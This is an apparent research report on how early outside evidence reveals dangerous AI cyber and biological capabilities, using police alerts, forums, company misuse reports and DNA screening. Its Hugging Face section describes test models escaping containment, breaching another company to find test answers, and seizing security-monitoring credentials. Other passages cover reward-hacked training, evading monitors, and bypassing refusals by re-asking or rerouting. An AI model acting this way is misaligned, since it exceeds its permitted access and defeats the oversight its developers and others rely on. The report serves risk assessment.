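The FBI's total is still evidence that many people believe AI helped to cheat them, and that the sums are large. It doesn't help in judging whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. A criminal can use a simple voice clone to steal a fortune from a rich, trusting victim. A model that discovers zero-days might not appear in any complaint, because the victims would see only the break-in.

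Police warnings about particular tools are more informative. On November 13, 2026, the FBI issued an alert about ARTEX, which Markovic describes. The FBI warned that attackers had been using the framework since at least August against organisations in finance, government, defence, healthcare, energy and other sectors. The alert is confirmation from outside the security industry that researchers do not run all ARTEX consoles, but it does not show what share they run.

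Europol and the British authorities have relied more on written assessments than on counts of AI crimes. In its March 2025 assessment of serious and organised crime, Europol warned that AI was helping criminal networks automate and expand their operations, which is mostly a judgement about volume. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre made a more specific prediction about capability in May 2025. It considered fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyberattacks unlikely before 2027 and expected that skilled people would have to stay involved. Exploit_agent, which Google reported six weeks before the end of 2026, comes close to contradicting this prediction, but it attacks websites that are late to install a patch, which is probably not what the Centre meant by advanced.

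## How early the signals come

Google published its first case of fully automated exploitation in November 2026, seven months after Anthropic showed that a model could turn security patches into working exploits. Anyone who relied only on Google's report learned of the danger seven months later than they could have, but may still have had time to prepare for something worse.

### Three clocks

Three intervals matter. The *laboratory clock* starts with a test result showing that a model has an ability and ends with the first published sign that attackers have the same ability. The *release clock* starts on the day outsiders can use the model and ends with that same sign. The *harm clock* starts with the sign and ends with widespread harm. Only the harm clock measures lead time, the time defenders have to act.

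Suppose a company finds a new ability in January and releases the model in March. An investigator publishes the first criminal case in September, and such attacks become common the following June. The first published case then comes eight months after the discovery (the laboratory clock), six months after the release (the release clock) and nine months before the attacks become common (the harm clock).

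lead time = (laboratory finding to widespread harm) − (laboratory finding to sign) = 17 − 8 = 9 months

The sign appears long after the laboratory test but still gives nine months' warning. Anyone who believed the January test had 17 months' warning. A late sign is therefore most useful when the laboratory finding was missing, disputed or secret, or when nobody tested the model properly.

### What the laboratories found, and when

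OpenAI has published the clearest series of dated findings. Its Preparedness Framework, which dates from 2023, has two upper levels, High and Critical, whose cyber definitions closely match Tiers 2 and 3 of the company's governance framework. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports scores on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player must break into a prepared system and retrieve a hidden string. GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. On December 10, OpenAI announced that it would plan as though each new model could reach High, and the first model to do so came 57 days later.

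OpenAI gave that rating as a precaution. It had studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and concluded that each had required three skills: discovering advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to scale up or avoid notice. It chose one benchmark for each skill. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three benchmarks, so the company could no longer rule out a High rating, although it had no definitive evidence that the model warranted one.

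The previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, had fallen short on consistency. It scored 87% on the benchmark for that skill, and the next model scored 90%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap was about three runs out of 102. OpenAI also considered other evidence, but on that benchmark alone, chance could have made the first High rating come one model earlier or later.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reports that the model found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. When models were tested on Firefox flaws that its developers had already fixed, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. Engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in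 the evening and had one the next morning.

On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company could not rule out a Critical rating for its upcoming model Astra. On September 1, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating, the first at that level. Astra had built a chain of exploits that took over a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. In a test involving known flaws, it also found and used two unknown ones.

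The main published cases of real attacks fall between these dates.

| Date | In the laboratory | In the real world |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 scores 27% on capture-the-flag challenges | Anthropic reports data theft and extortion at 17 or more organisations |
| Mid-September 2025 | | Anthropic detects the GTG-1002 espionage campaign |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scores 76% | Anthropic publishes the GTG-1002 case |
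| February 5, 2026 | OpenAI treats a model as High for the first time | |
| April 7, 2026 | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | |
| May 11, 2026 | | Google reports a zero-day exploit that it believes criminals developed with AI |
| August 7, 2026 | OpenAI cannot rule out Critical for Astra | |
| September 1, 2026 | OpenAI rates Astra Critical | |
| September 2026 | | Google and Anthropic report attacks in which AI agents did most of the work |
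| November 16, 2026 | | Google reports exploit_agent |

The May date comes from Expert Insights' *Google Disrupts First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Campaign* (2026). Pairing the findings with the cases gives these readings of the laboratory clock:

| Laboratory finding | Real-world sign | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| First High rating | GTG-1002 detected | about −20 weeks |
| First High rating | Google's zero-day case | 95 days |
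| First High rating | Exploit_agent | 284 days |
| Mythos Preview announced | Exploit_agent | 223 days |
| Critical not ruled out for Astra | None published by December 5, 2026 | at least 120 days |

The 223 days between Mythos Preview and exploit_agent are probably the most meaningful figure, because both systems turned patches into exploits. But the two are a poor match. Anthropic tested its model on browsers and operating systems with strong defences, while exploit_agent attacked ordinary web applications, which weaker models could probably have done before April. If so, the count should start from an earlier date. The end date may also be too late, because Google doesn't know how long the operator had been running the system.

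The table leaves out one real intrusion because no attacker was involved. Some weeks before the Astra finding, another OpenAI model was being tested for hacking ability when it broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Signs of this kind can appear before criminals get hold of the model.

The lack of a shared scale weakens the comparison further. Anthropic has no cyber threshold in its scaling policy, so nobody has formally rated Mythos Preview on OpenAI's scale. Read literally, Anthropic's description of the model comes close to OpenAI's definition of Critical. Counting it as Critical would move the first Critical finding from August back to April and change some of the intervals by four months. But Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that sceptics pointed to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which performed about as well as Mythos Preview on a range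 of cyber benchmarks. OpenAI rated no model before Astra above High. Either Mythos Preview also falls short of Critical, or the benchmarks don't measure what makes it better, or the two companies would judge the same model differently.

The scale is also about to change. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the Preparedness Framework, so a later High rating may not mean the same as the one in February.

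### The campaign that came before the rating

GTG-1002 looks like an exception to the rule that laboratories know first. Anthropic detected the campaign almost five months before OpenAI first treated a model as High, and disclosed it about three months before.

Part of this comes from comparing two different companies, since the attackers used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ratings cover OpenAI's models. Anthropic might well have found the relevant abilities in its own tests before September 2025, but it had no threshold for them, so it had no crossing to announce.

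The campaign also fell short of High as OpenAI defined it in February 2026, in almost the same terms as Tier 2. People still approved the major steps, so Claude had not automated whole attacks, and the group relied on standard tools instead of new exploits. The passwords that Claude invented were a failure of consistency, and inconsistency also kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High. On this reading, the campaign came before the rating because it required less ability than the rating does.

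However, OpenAI's December 2025 post defined High differently, to include models that could "meaningfully assist with complex, stealthy enterprise or industrial intrusion operations". Claude arguably did that in September. If so, real-world use came several months before OpenAI's rating under the December definition, though the case is not an exception under the February one.

More generally, attackers will find things that the tests missed if they put more work into drawing out a model's abilities than its testers did. GTG-1002, for example, had built its own software around Claude. In December 2025, Fouad Matin of OpenAI said of attacks that rely on a model working for long periods that "in any defended environment this would be caught pretty easily" (Axios, *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*). By then, Anthropic had confirmed that GTG-1002 had broken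 into a handful of organisations, although it did catch the campaign.

So the case is decent evidence that an outside signal can arrive before a formal rating, but much weaker evidence that it can arrive before anyone in a laboratory knows what the model can do.

### Where the months go

There is at least one figure for each of the four steps that separate a model from a public signal.

| Step | Delay | What the figure describes |
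|---|---|---|
| Access | 4 to 7 months | How far open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking |
| Adoption | 18 and 27 months | Time from ChatGPT's release to the first mention of AI in two fraud communities on Dread |
| Detection | Up to 9 months | A Chinese group's use of Claude against Vietnamese targets |
| Publication | About 2 months | GTG-1002, from detection to Anthropic's report |

The longest figures add up to almost four years, yet exploit_agent appeared about seven months after Mythos Preview. The figures come from different cases, and some describe the slowest criminals. The first attackers to adopt a tool are much faster, and those are the attackers an early warning system needs to find.

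Access can be immediate if a company releases a model with weak safeguards, but it can also take much longer than the table suggests. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, who had already been using it for several weeks when it was announced. While only a few vetted organisations can use a model, the delay counted from its release has hardly begun, although the delay counted from when the laboratory had it is already growing.

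Sundriyal and colleagues found AI terms in Dread's hacking community straight after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The first mention in the bank fraud community came in May 2024, and the first among the money launderers in February 2025. But the bank fraud community produced only three mentions in total, and the money launderers only five. If three mentions fall at random across the 35 months that the study counts after the release, there is about an 11% chance that all three land after month 18. The bank fraud community's 18-month delay could therefore easily be chance.

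The same calculation for the launderers' five mentions gives a probability of less than one in a thousand, which would suggest that the 27-month gap is not due to chance. But this assumes the five mentions were separate. If they all came from one conversation, the probability rises to about 23%. The date of the first mention also doesn't establish when use began.

Some signals came long after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. OpenAI disclosed in February 2024, almost 15 months later, that five state-backed groups had used it. The elite forum Exploit opened its AI section in March 2025, about 27 months after the release. But the ChatGPT of 2022 had little hacking ability. A model that can break into systems by itself gives criminals a better reason to switch, so they may adopt it sooner.

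How soon a case is detected and published depends more on investigators than on criminals. The oldest cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report could have been about nine months old when outsiders read about them. Even the FBI's fairly prompt alert about ARTEX came at least two months after the attacks began. The company or agency that finds a case has more lead time than everyone else. Anthropic knew about the GTG-1002 case two months before the public did, and presumably used some of that time to warn victims.

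### The open-weight gap as warning time

Defenders can forecast one of these delays before criminals act. When a closed model shows a new ability, an open-weight model with a similar ability will probably follow, and nobody can withdraw it once it is released. The expected lag between the two gives defenders a rough date to prepare for.

The most detailed measurement comes from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026. AISI gave each model 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst could solve to ones that need ten years of security experience. It also tested how far the models could get on their own in simulated networks. One of these tests is a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours.

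On the short tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released four months earlier. On the 32-step attack, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks when it was released, but still well behind the strongest closed American models.

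Since GPT-5.3-Codex was OpenAI's first High model, the comparison implies that anyone could use a model close to High, without monitoring, about four months after the rating. It was also cheap to run. At advertised prices, a long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model sometimes refused a task, but the testers got past this just by asking again.

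In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matched the scores that closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. This doesn't mean that the gap has widened since July, because the two groups used different tests and models. In May, Epoch AI had put the gap across all subjects at four months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis posted on LessWrong, found a gap of 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks but only 4 to 6 on public ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, so the private figure is probably closer to the gap in general ability, but the shorter estimate is safer for defenders to plan with.

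Someone using the institute's range in April would have predicted that an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview between early August and early November. That was about right for one task. At the end of October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox fixes into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The developers had published the fixes but had not yet shipped them, so users could not have protected themselves by updating. On average, however, GLM-5.3 was still at the level of closed models from before Mythos Preview, which shows that an average gap can hide the fact that a model has caught up on the task that matters.

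The institute calls the gap a preparation time, and Anthropic tried to use it that way. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave Mythos Preview to large technology companies and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, with up to $100 million in usage credits, so they could fix flaws before similar models spread. Anthropic warned in the same announcement that such models would spread soon.

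The difficulty is that software gets fixed slowly. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, more than 99% of the vulnerabilities the model had found were still unpatched. Anthropic's disclosure rules allow up to 90 days plus another 45, or about four and a half months, before it publishes the details of a flaw. That is longer than the low end of the open-weight gap, and users still have to install the patch afterward. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back the weights of its GLM-5.3 model for two weeks because of its hacking ability. That delay is useful for testing safeguards but helps very little with patching.

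The gap also doesn't account for people who get into the closed model itself with a jailbreak or a stolen account. It measures when attackers could have the ability, not when they will use it. An alarm based on the gap is early because it doesn't depend on what criminals are doing, but for the same reason it will sometimes warn of attacks that never happen.

### How long the harm clock runs

Lead time is the hardest of the three to measure, because nobody has defined when harm becomes widespread. The GTG-1002 case at least gives a lower bound. Anthropic published it in November 2025, and eight months later Hughes and colleagues still saw no major disruption to ordinary hacking on the forums. By September 2026, Anthropic was finding similar methods among every class of attacker it investigated. The method therefore took up to ten months to spread among capable attackers and more than eight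 to change ordinary hacking, which gave defenders who took the November report seriously a reasonable amount of time to respond.

ARTEX is a less reassuring example. The surge in new consoles began after October 8, and the FBI issued its alert on November 13, five weeks later. Once someone has packaged an ability into a free tool, the remaining lead time may be only weeks, and an official warning can take most of that time to arrive.

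The sceptics also point out that the release of GPT-5.5 led to no catastrophe. That is some evidence against a very short delay between release and harm. But there may have been no catastrophe because the ability is harmless, because safeguards worked, or because attackers haven't started using it yet. The Dread figures show how long attackers can take to do so.

A fixed delay also costs more when models improve faster. According to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a think tank paper, the UK government estimates that AI cyber capabilities now double every four months, where they used to double every eight. If a signal arrives seven months after the laboratory finding, the best models will meanwhile have improved by

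2^(7/8) ≈ 1.8 times at the old pace, and 2^(7/4) ≈ 3.4 times at the new one.

A defender who prepares for the attack in the report is preparing for a model that is well out of date, regardless of what exactly is doubling.

### Predicting exploits from forum talk

Security researchers have long used online discussion to try to predict which software flaws attackers will exploit. This work is the closest precedent for using forums as an early warning of AI capability.

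*Predicting enterprise cyber incidents using social network analysis* (2018) maps who replies to whom on dark web forums and identifies "experts", users whose posts about much-discussed vulnerabilities attract attention from other members within a set period. It then tracks how other users interact with these experts over time and uses the changes to generate warnings of attacks on companies. Measures based on discussions of vulnerabilities predicted attacks better than general measures of how well connected users were or how much they posted.

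Other researchers tried to predict different events. *Cream Skimming the Underground* (2023) uses CrimeBB, the same collection as Hughes and colleagues, to find posts about exploits that people are trying out on real targets. It argues that forums have more current information about this than public exploit databases do. *Expected Exploitability* (2021) tries to predict an earlier event, whether anyone will develop a working exploit.

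The lead time depends on the kind of flaw. For a zero-day there may be none, because the attack can happen before the flaw has an entry in any catalogue, as the 2018 study acknowledges. For a flaw already public, a forum warning gives at most the time between disclosure and the first attacks. If a specialist needs three weeks to write an exploit, forum talk in the first week leaves defenders two weeks to install the patch.

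AI is shrinking that window. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent security patches for Firefox, and it built working exploits for eight of them without help. From 21 Windows patches, it produced eight complete attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. The Decoder quotes the researchers' conclusion that one person can now turn a month of patches into exploits "in a single afternoon". At that speed, the first forum post and the first attack may come on the same day, and many warnings from a prediction method trained on older attacks would arrive too late to use.

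False alarms are a problem because most vulnerabilities never lead to an attack. As an invented example, suppose attackers exploit 50 of 1,000 new vulnerabilities. A system with a sensitivity of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10% would correctly flag 40 of the 50 and wrongly flag 95 of the other 950, so only about 30% of its alarms would be right. A security team can tolerate this, because a false alarm just means it installs a patch sooner than it had to. For an AI company, a false alarm could mean delaying a model for weeks.

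The method would be even harder to apply to AI. A known vulnerability has a catalogue number, so a post that cites the number is clearly about that flaw, whereas a post that mentions Claude could be about almost anything. Researchers can also check later whether attackers exploited a flaw, but they have no similar way to check whether a model gave small groups substantial uplift.

The most useful lesson is probably that when a few respected members of a forum start asking each other detailed questions about a model, this deserves more attention than far more posts from everyone else. But to find out how reliable this sign is, researchers would need many past cases in which a model did or did not cross a threshold. Vulnerability researchers have thousands of flaws to learn from, whereas OpenAI has announced only two such crossings in cyber, the first as a precaution.

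## What these sources cannot see

A late signal can still be useful, but models might cross some dangerous capability thresholds without ever producing one. When a gang breaks into hundreds of companies, some of the victims will call an investigator, but a state laboratory that plans its experiments with a model may leave no evidence that an outsider could find.

### Hackers who leave little trace

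Outside evidence covers cyberattack better than any other domain, but it is more likely to show that a model has crossed OpenAI's Tier 2 than Tier 3. A model that crossed Tier 2 would help small criminal groups, which are so numerous that some are bound to be careless. The zero-day exploits of Tier 3 would be most useful to state intelligence services, which are few and disciplined and have no reason to sell them on a forum. A victim may eventually find such an exploit, but can't tell from the exploit alone whether a person or a model discovered the flaw.

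Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group, apparently the one other researchers call Midnight Blizzard, whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware. If any had, the agents rewrote the malware until nothing flagged it. Investigators who study recovered samples would therefore tend to see versions the group had already replaced. Anthropic could see this because the group used Claude. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, the only evidence would have come from its victims.

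Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company used the open-weight model GLM-5.2, running on its own servers, to investigate a break-in, and that none of the attacker's data left its systems. Attackers who run an open-weight model on their own servers get the same privacy, but their model will be some months behind the best closed ones. A spy might accept that more readily than an ordinary criminal.

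Many users combine models, so an AI company may see only part of a project. A Chinese defence researcher who used Claude to build software for suppressing air defences also connected it to a model on an internal network. In one of Anthropic's biology cases, a reseller automatically redirected requests to a competitor's more permissive model if Claude would refuse them. As one company's safeguards improve, the most dangerous requests go to other models, and its records become less representative of what people are trying to do.

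People who use stolen or resold accounts leave records under somebody else's name. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters used one stolen API key for about three weeks to attack more organisations. One reseller hid its customers' work by using a service with zero data retention, which means that nobody stores the prompts.

Users' confusion about which model they are using occasionally helps investigators. Anthropic found that Moonshot, a Chinese AI developer, had silently passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days. One of these customers, probably linked to the Chinese military, was analysing surveillance footage and thought Moonshot's own model was doing the work.

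Researchers who monitor criminal forums can miss what happens in closed channels. One French-speaking ShinyHunters affiliate sold stolen card data through an app inside Telegram and had newly stolen passwords and keys delivered to a Telegram group. A program that copies public forums would miss both. Researchers can get into some private channels by posing as customers, but this is slow and legally awkward, and members may throw them out at any time.

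Private channels hide real activity from these sources, which also contain false claims about activity that never happened. Sellers of tools such as WormGPT have exaggerated for years, and intruders also boast. Attackers who broke into one energy company said they could control the electric car chargers in its customers' homes, a claim that Anthropic reports but does not confirm. Dismissing every such claim would avoid many false alarms but miss the few claims that are true.

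Police takedowns can also make forum counts misleading. Suppose researchers follow 1,000 sellers on ten forums, and police close one forum with 300 of them. If 100 move to the other nine forums and 200 to private channels, the researchers' count falls by 20% although nobody has stopped selling. Tracking where well-known sellers go would give a better measure of activity than the total. Bans by AI companies also push users elsewhere. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributed to Alibaba, the traffic quickly shifted to a second pool.

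### Why biology has no forum to watch

Hersman (2026) writes in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* that cyberattacks are common and fairly predictable, while there are very few known cases of biological misuse. Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, adds that governments classify much of what they know about the biological threat.

Someone planning a mass-casualty outbreak would not produce the advertisements, prices and customer reviews that researchers study on criminal forums, and neither would a state weapons programme. Cybercrime has markets because criminals commit the same crimes repeatedly for money and profit from buying from specialists. Someone planning an outbreak has no continuing business of this kind and has every reason to keep the plan secret. A state weapons programme has its own staff and suppliers.

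People who help develop a weapon may not know they are doing so. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research. A scientist in that position could ask a model for help with no ill intent for an investigator to detect.

The first clear sign of a dangerous capability could be the harm itself, and the cause of that harm can be hard to identify. In 1984, followers of the religious leader Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated salad bars in an Oregon town with salmonella, and 751 people fell ill. Health officials at first suspected poor hygiene among food handlers, and investigators found the group's laboratory only about a year later. Anthropic notes that a deliberate release of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, would also be hard to tell from a natural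 outbreak.

Outside evidence is scarce just as laboratory tests are becoming less conclusive. Anthropic says tests clearly placed its 2025 models well below the level at which they could help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but it can't give the same assurance about its current models. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment posted on LessWrong, agrees with Anthropic that the model is probably below the higher biological threshold, but says this level of testing will probably be too shallow for stronger models.

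### Five cases from Anthropic's records

The best outside evidence on biology so far comes from an AI company's own records. Anthropic included five biological cases in its September 2026 report and believes no company had published such evidence before. It did not name the countries or institutions. The users were working scientists who had bypassed its regional restrictions, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them meant harm.

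The first case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to study changes that would make chikungunya spread more easily and evade immunity. They appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military institute. Anthropic traced the request to the reseller that diverted refused prompts, and found that it served dozens of life scientists. Anthropic banned the accounts, helped take down the relay networks, and told other AI companies and government authorities. The operator was back within days. Claude later gave editorial help with papers from the same research, which led Anthropic to infer that the project had gone beyond a funding proposal.

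In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how bird flu adapts to mammals. The classifiers restricted this work to Anthropic's weakest models, and Anthropic judged the help mostly clerical. In the third, a reseller's customer had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The application's stated aim was to weaken a virus, so the classifiers did not block it.

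The other two researchers worked on venoms and toxins in state-supported programmes, largely with medical aims. One told Claude to describe the toxins vaguely in progress reports. Anthropic banned both for using Claude from regions it does not serve, not for weapons work.

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in hostile states and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, although some could also have had harmful uses. In the CNN report *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, McPhillips described all 35 as involving "potentially concerning activity". Anyone who used CNN's count as an indicator would greatly overstate the number of worrying projects.

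Some politicians took the report as an argument for regulation. Common Dreams quotes Greg Casar, a US congressman, as saying "we're counting on AI corporations to voluntarily block weapons of mass destruction". Casar is right about the dependence on companies, since outsiders know about these cases only because Anthropic chose to publish them. But Anthropic does not consider them evidence of an imminent threat.

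The cases are also weak evidence that a model has crossed a threshold. None of the five users was a novice, so the cases provide little evidence about the lower biological threshold, which concerns people with basic training. They are more relevant to the higher threshold, since producing a grant application in an hour saves an expert significant time. But drafting a proposal falls far short of replacing the scarce specialists a weapons team would need.

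In several cases, Anthropic had reason to be suspicious before it had determined what the research was for, because users had disguised their locations and shared accounts. A scientist at a respected institute in a country that Anthropic serves would not need to do this, and would be much harder to detect.

AI companies can sometimes see a weapons project before anyone uses the weapon. Anthropic found a team in northern Yemen that was using Claude to write guidance software for rockets. The team test-fired one and, within hours, asked Claude why the test had apparently failed. Biologists who consulted a model about a failed experiment would leave a similar record, but they might describe the experiment as vaccine research. A guided rocket is harder to present as harmless.

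### Orders for synthetic DNA

People who want to make a biological agent need physical materials as well as advice, and some would order synthetic DNA. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* recommends mandatory screening of these orders as a safeguard at a physical "chokepoint". Screening might also produce a signal that doesn't depend on which model the buyer used or whether the model's developer can see that use.

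*Providers* (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2025) summarises a US screening framework for companies that sell synthetic nucleic acids to federally funded researchers. The companies are expected to check orders for sequences of concern, verify that customers who order them are legitimate, and keep records. These records could show that more people with no laboratory affiliation are trying to buy dangerous sequences. That would be some evidence that the barrier to entry has fallen, but it would not show that AI was the cause.

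Suppose suppliers flag 20 orders a year from people of this kind. That number would typically vary by four or five in either direction by chance, so a jump to 40 after the release of a new model would be worth investigating. But the suppliers may have changed their methods. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *FAQs*, the framework called on suppliers to check shorter stretches of sequence from October 13, 2026, and to look for pieces ordered over time that fit together. Both changes could raise the number of flagged orders even if the buyers stayed the same.

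It is also unclear how many suppliers follow these rules. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *For Providers & Benchtop Manufacturers* explains that the framework came from an executive order that the Trump administration rescinded in January 2025. The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* argues for mandatory screening and supports a bill in Congress, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026. The article also warns that screening is less reliable when AI redesigns a dangerous sequence to no longer resemble known ones.

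A buyer can also split an order among several suppliers so that each sees only a harmless-looking part. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) proposes a shared database of flagged sequences and customer profiles to catch this. Without such a database, order data have the same weakness as AI companies' records, since nobody sees the whole project.

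Nucleic acid orders leave little time to act. EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Ecosystem* (2025) reports that short pieces can arrive within 24 hours and gene-length ones in about a week. A supplier that flags an order before shipping it can stop it. If someone notices a suspicious pattern only after shipment, the time left to act depends on how long the buyer's remaining laboratory work takes, which might be months for a novice and much less for an expert.

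DNA orders provide no information about chemical weapons, and little about institutes that already have the materials they need. The bird flu researcher's files, for example, suggested that the group had samples of the virus. Screening is therefore better suited to detecting novices than state laboratories, while Anthropic's five cases all involved trained scientists. The two sources complement each other, but both sources would miss a novice who gets advice from an open-weight model and materials from a supplier that does not screen.

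### Capabilities that first appear inside a company

An AI company could automate its entire research department without prompting any unusual posts on criminal forums. The company's own staff are the first to use a model that can do AI research. Criminals want models that break into systems or write convincing messages, and few have the computing power to train a leading model.

Requests from rival developers are the closest thing to an outside signal. Anthropic found that Alibaba and Z.ai had copied Claude's answers and used it to help build their training systems. These requests could give Anthropic some idea of how useful Claude is to other researchers, but the two companies had access only to released models, which may be well behind those Anthropic uses internally.

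Misaligned systems, which pursue aims that their developers did not intend, are even harder to monitor. At the highest of OpenAI's provisional tiers for loss of control, a model is so stealthy that monitoring its actions and written reasoning "cannot reliably detect or rule out evasion of human control". A model that reached this tier could leave fewer signs than a weaker one. A year with few reported incidents might therefore mean that a company's models behaved as intended, or that they had learned to hide what they were doing.

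### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents came from a test of its own models' hacking ability, run with their usual refusals reduced. The models had escaped the test environment and searched Hugging Face's servers for the answers to the test. One was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other, which OpenAI later identified as the main driver of the intrusion, was a research prototype that it had never intended to release.

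Most of the dates come from Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026). The dates for OpenAI's earlier warnings come from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Inside OpenAI | Outside OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team sees agents reaching the internet without permission | |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff let the test continue | |
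| July 9 to 13 | | The agents attack Hugging Face, which detects and stops them |
| July 16 | | Hugging Face publishes the incident without knowing who was responsible |
| July 18 to 19 | Employees reportedly begin to see signs of the escape | |
| July 21 | | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| August 26 | | OpenAI publishes a report on the warnings it missed |

Hugging Face caught the intrusion and correctly concluded that an autonomous AI system had carried it out, but could not tell whose system it was. It assumed an attacker had used either a jailbroken commercial model or an open-weight one, and reported the case to the police. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, five days passed before OpenAI came forward. If OpenAI had stayed silent, the case might well have entered the statistics as a crime committed with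 AI.

It would not have been easy to correct that mistake from the traces on the servers. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* points out that the individual moves were familiar, and that the speed and autonomy of the operator, "human or model", were new. Some earlier intrusions by unknown AI-assisted attackers could in principle also have started in a laboratory. Investigators now have a reason to check, although there is no evidence that any did.

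OpenAI was in a much better position to see the problem coming. The first internal sign came about six weeks before the attack, and the June alert came 12 days before. OpenAI accepts that some of these early signals could have led to a faster response. It also found that training had sometimes rewarded models for getting around broken tools by unintended means, which only someone with access to the training records could have discovered. The staff's failure to act on the evidence was a bigger weakness in this case than a lack of evidence, and outsiders could not have pressed them to act because they could not see that evidence.

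Even internal records have limits. During the incident, the agents obtained credentials for part of OpenAI's security monitoring, and a more deceptive model might use such access to hide its activity. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all tests and all trial-and-error training in which models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

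The models in the breach also found their own way into a real company in pursuit of a test score, which comes close to OpenAI's description of Critical, its highest cyber level. OpenAI announced their role six weeks before it rated any model Critical, and the model it rated, Astra, had no part in the attack. The definition requires the ability to defeat many hardened systems, which one break-in does not prove. The breach was still a public warning about a model that no criminal could have used.

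An article posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office (2026) reports that a Meta model under development hacked an outside system after a testing company set up the test environment incorrectly. Such incidents alert the public when a model has escaped and someone has noticed, but they would not reveal a model that sabotaged its developer's research while staying inside the developer's own systems.

### Why OpenAI monitors manipulation after release

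OpenAI takes almost the opposite approach to manipulation. Its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, moved persuasion out of that framework and left it to usage rules and misuse investigations. The company's governance framework lists harmful manipulation as a risk but has no detailed tiers for it. OpenAI thinks many of the risks, such as influence operations, "are best addressed" by measures such as monitoring after release.

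The framework barely explains this, but there is a good case for it. Testers can measure whether a model's arguments change volunteers' minds, but they can't predict whether a propagandist will find an audience, which depends on accounts, money and luck. OpenAI also observes that malicious activity is rarely limited to one platform, so a test of one model leaves out much of what makes a campaign work.

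In a dating scam described in Anthropic's September report, a Chinese app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people, who talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. The instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-playing app, and Claude stayed in character in nearly all the exchanges that Anthropic sampled. Nobody could have told from a single conversation that the studio was charging people who thought they were talking to humans. Investigators could see this by looking at the whole operation, including the apps and the payments.

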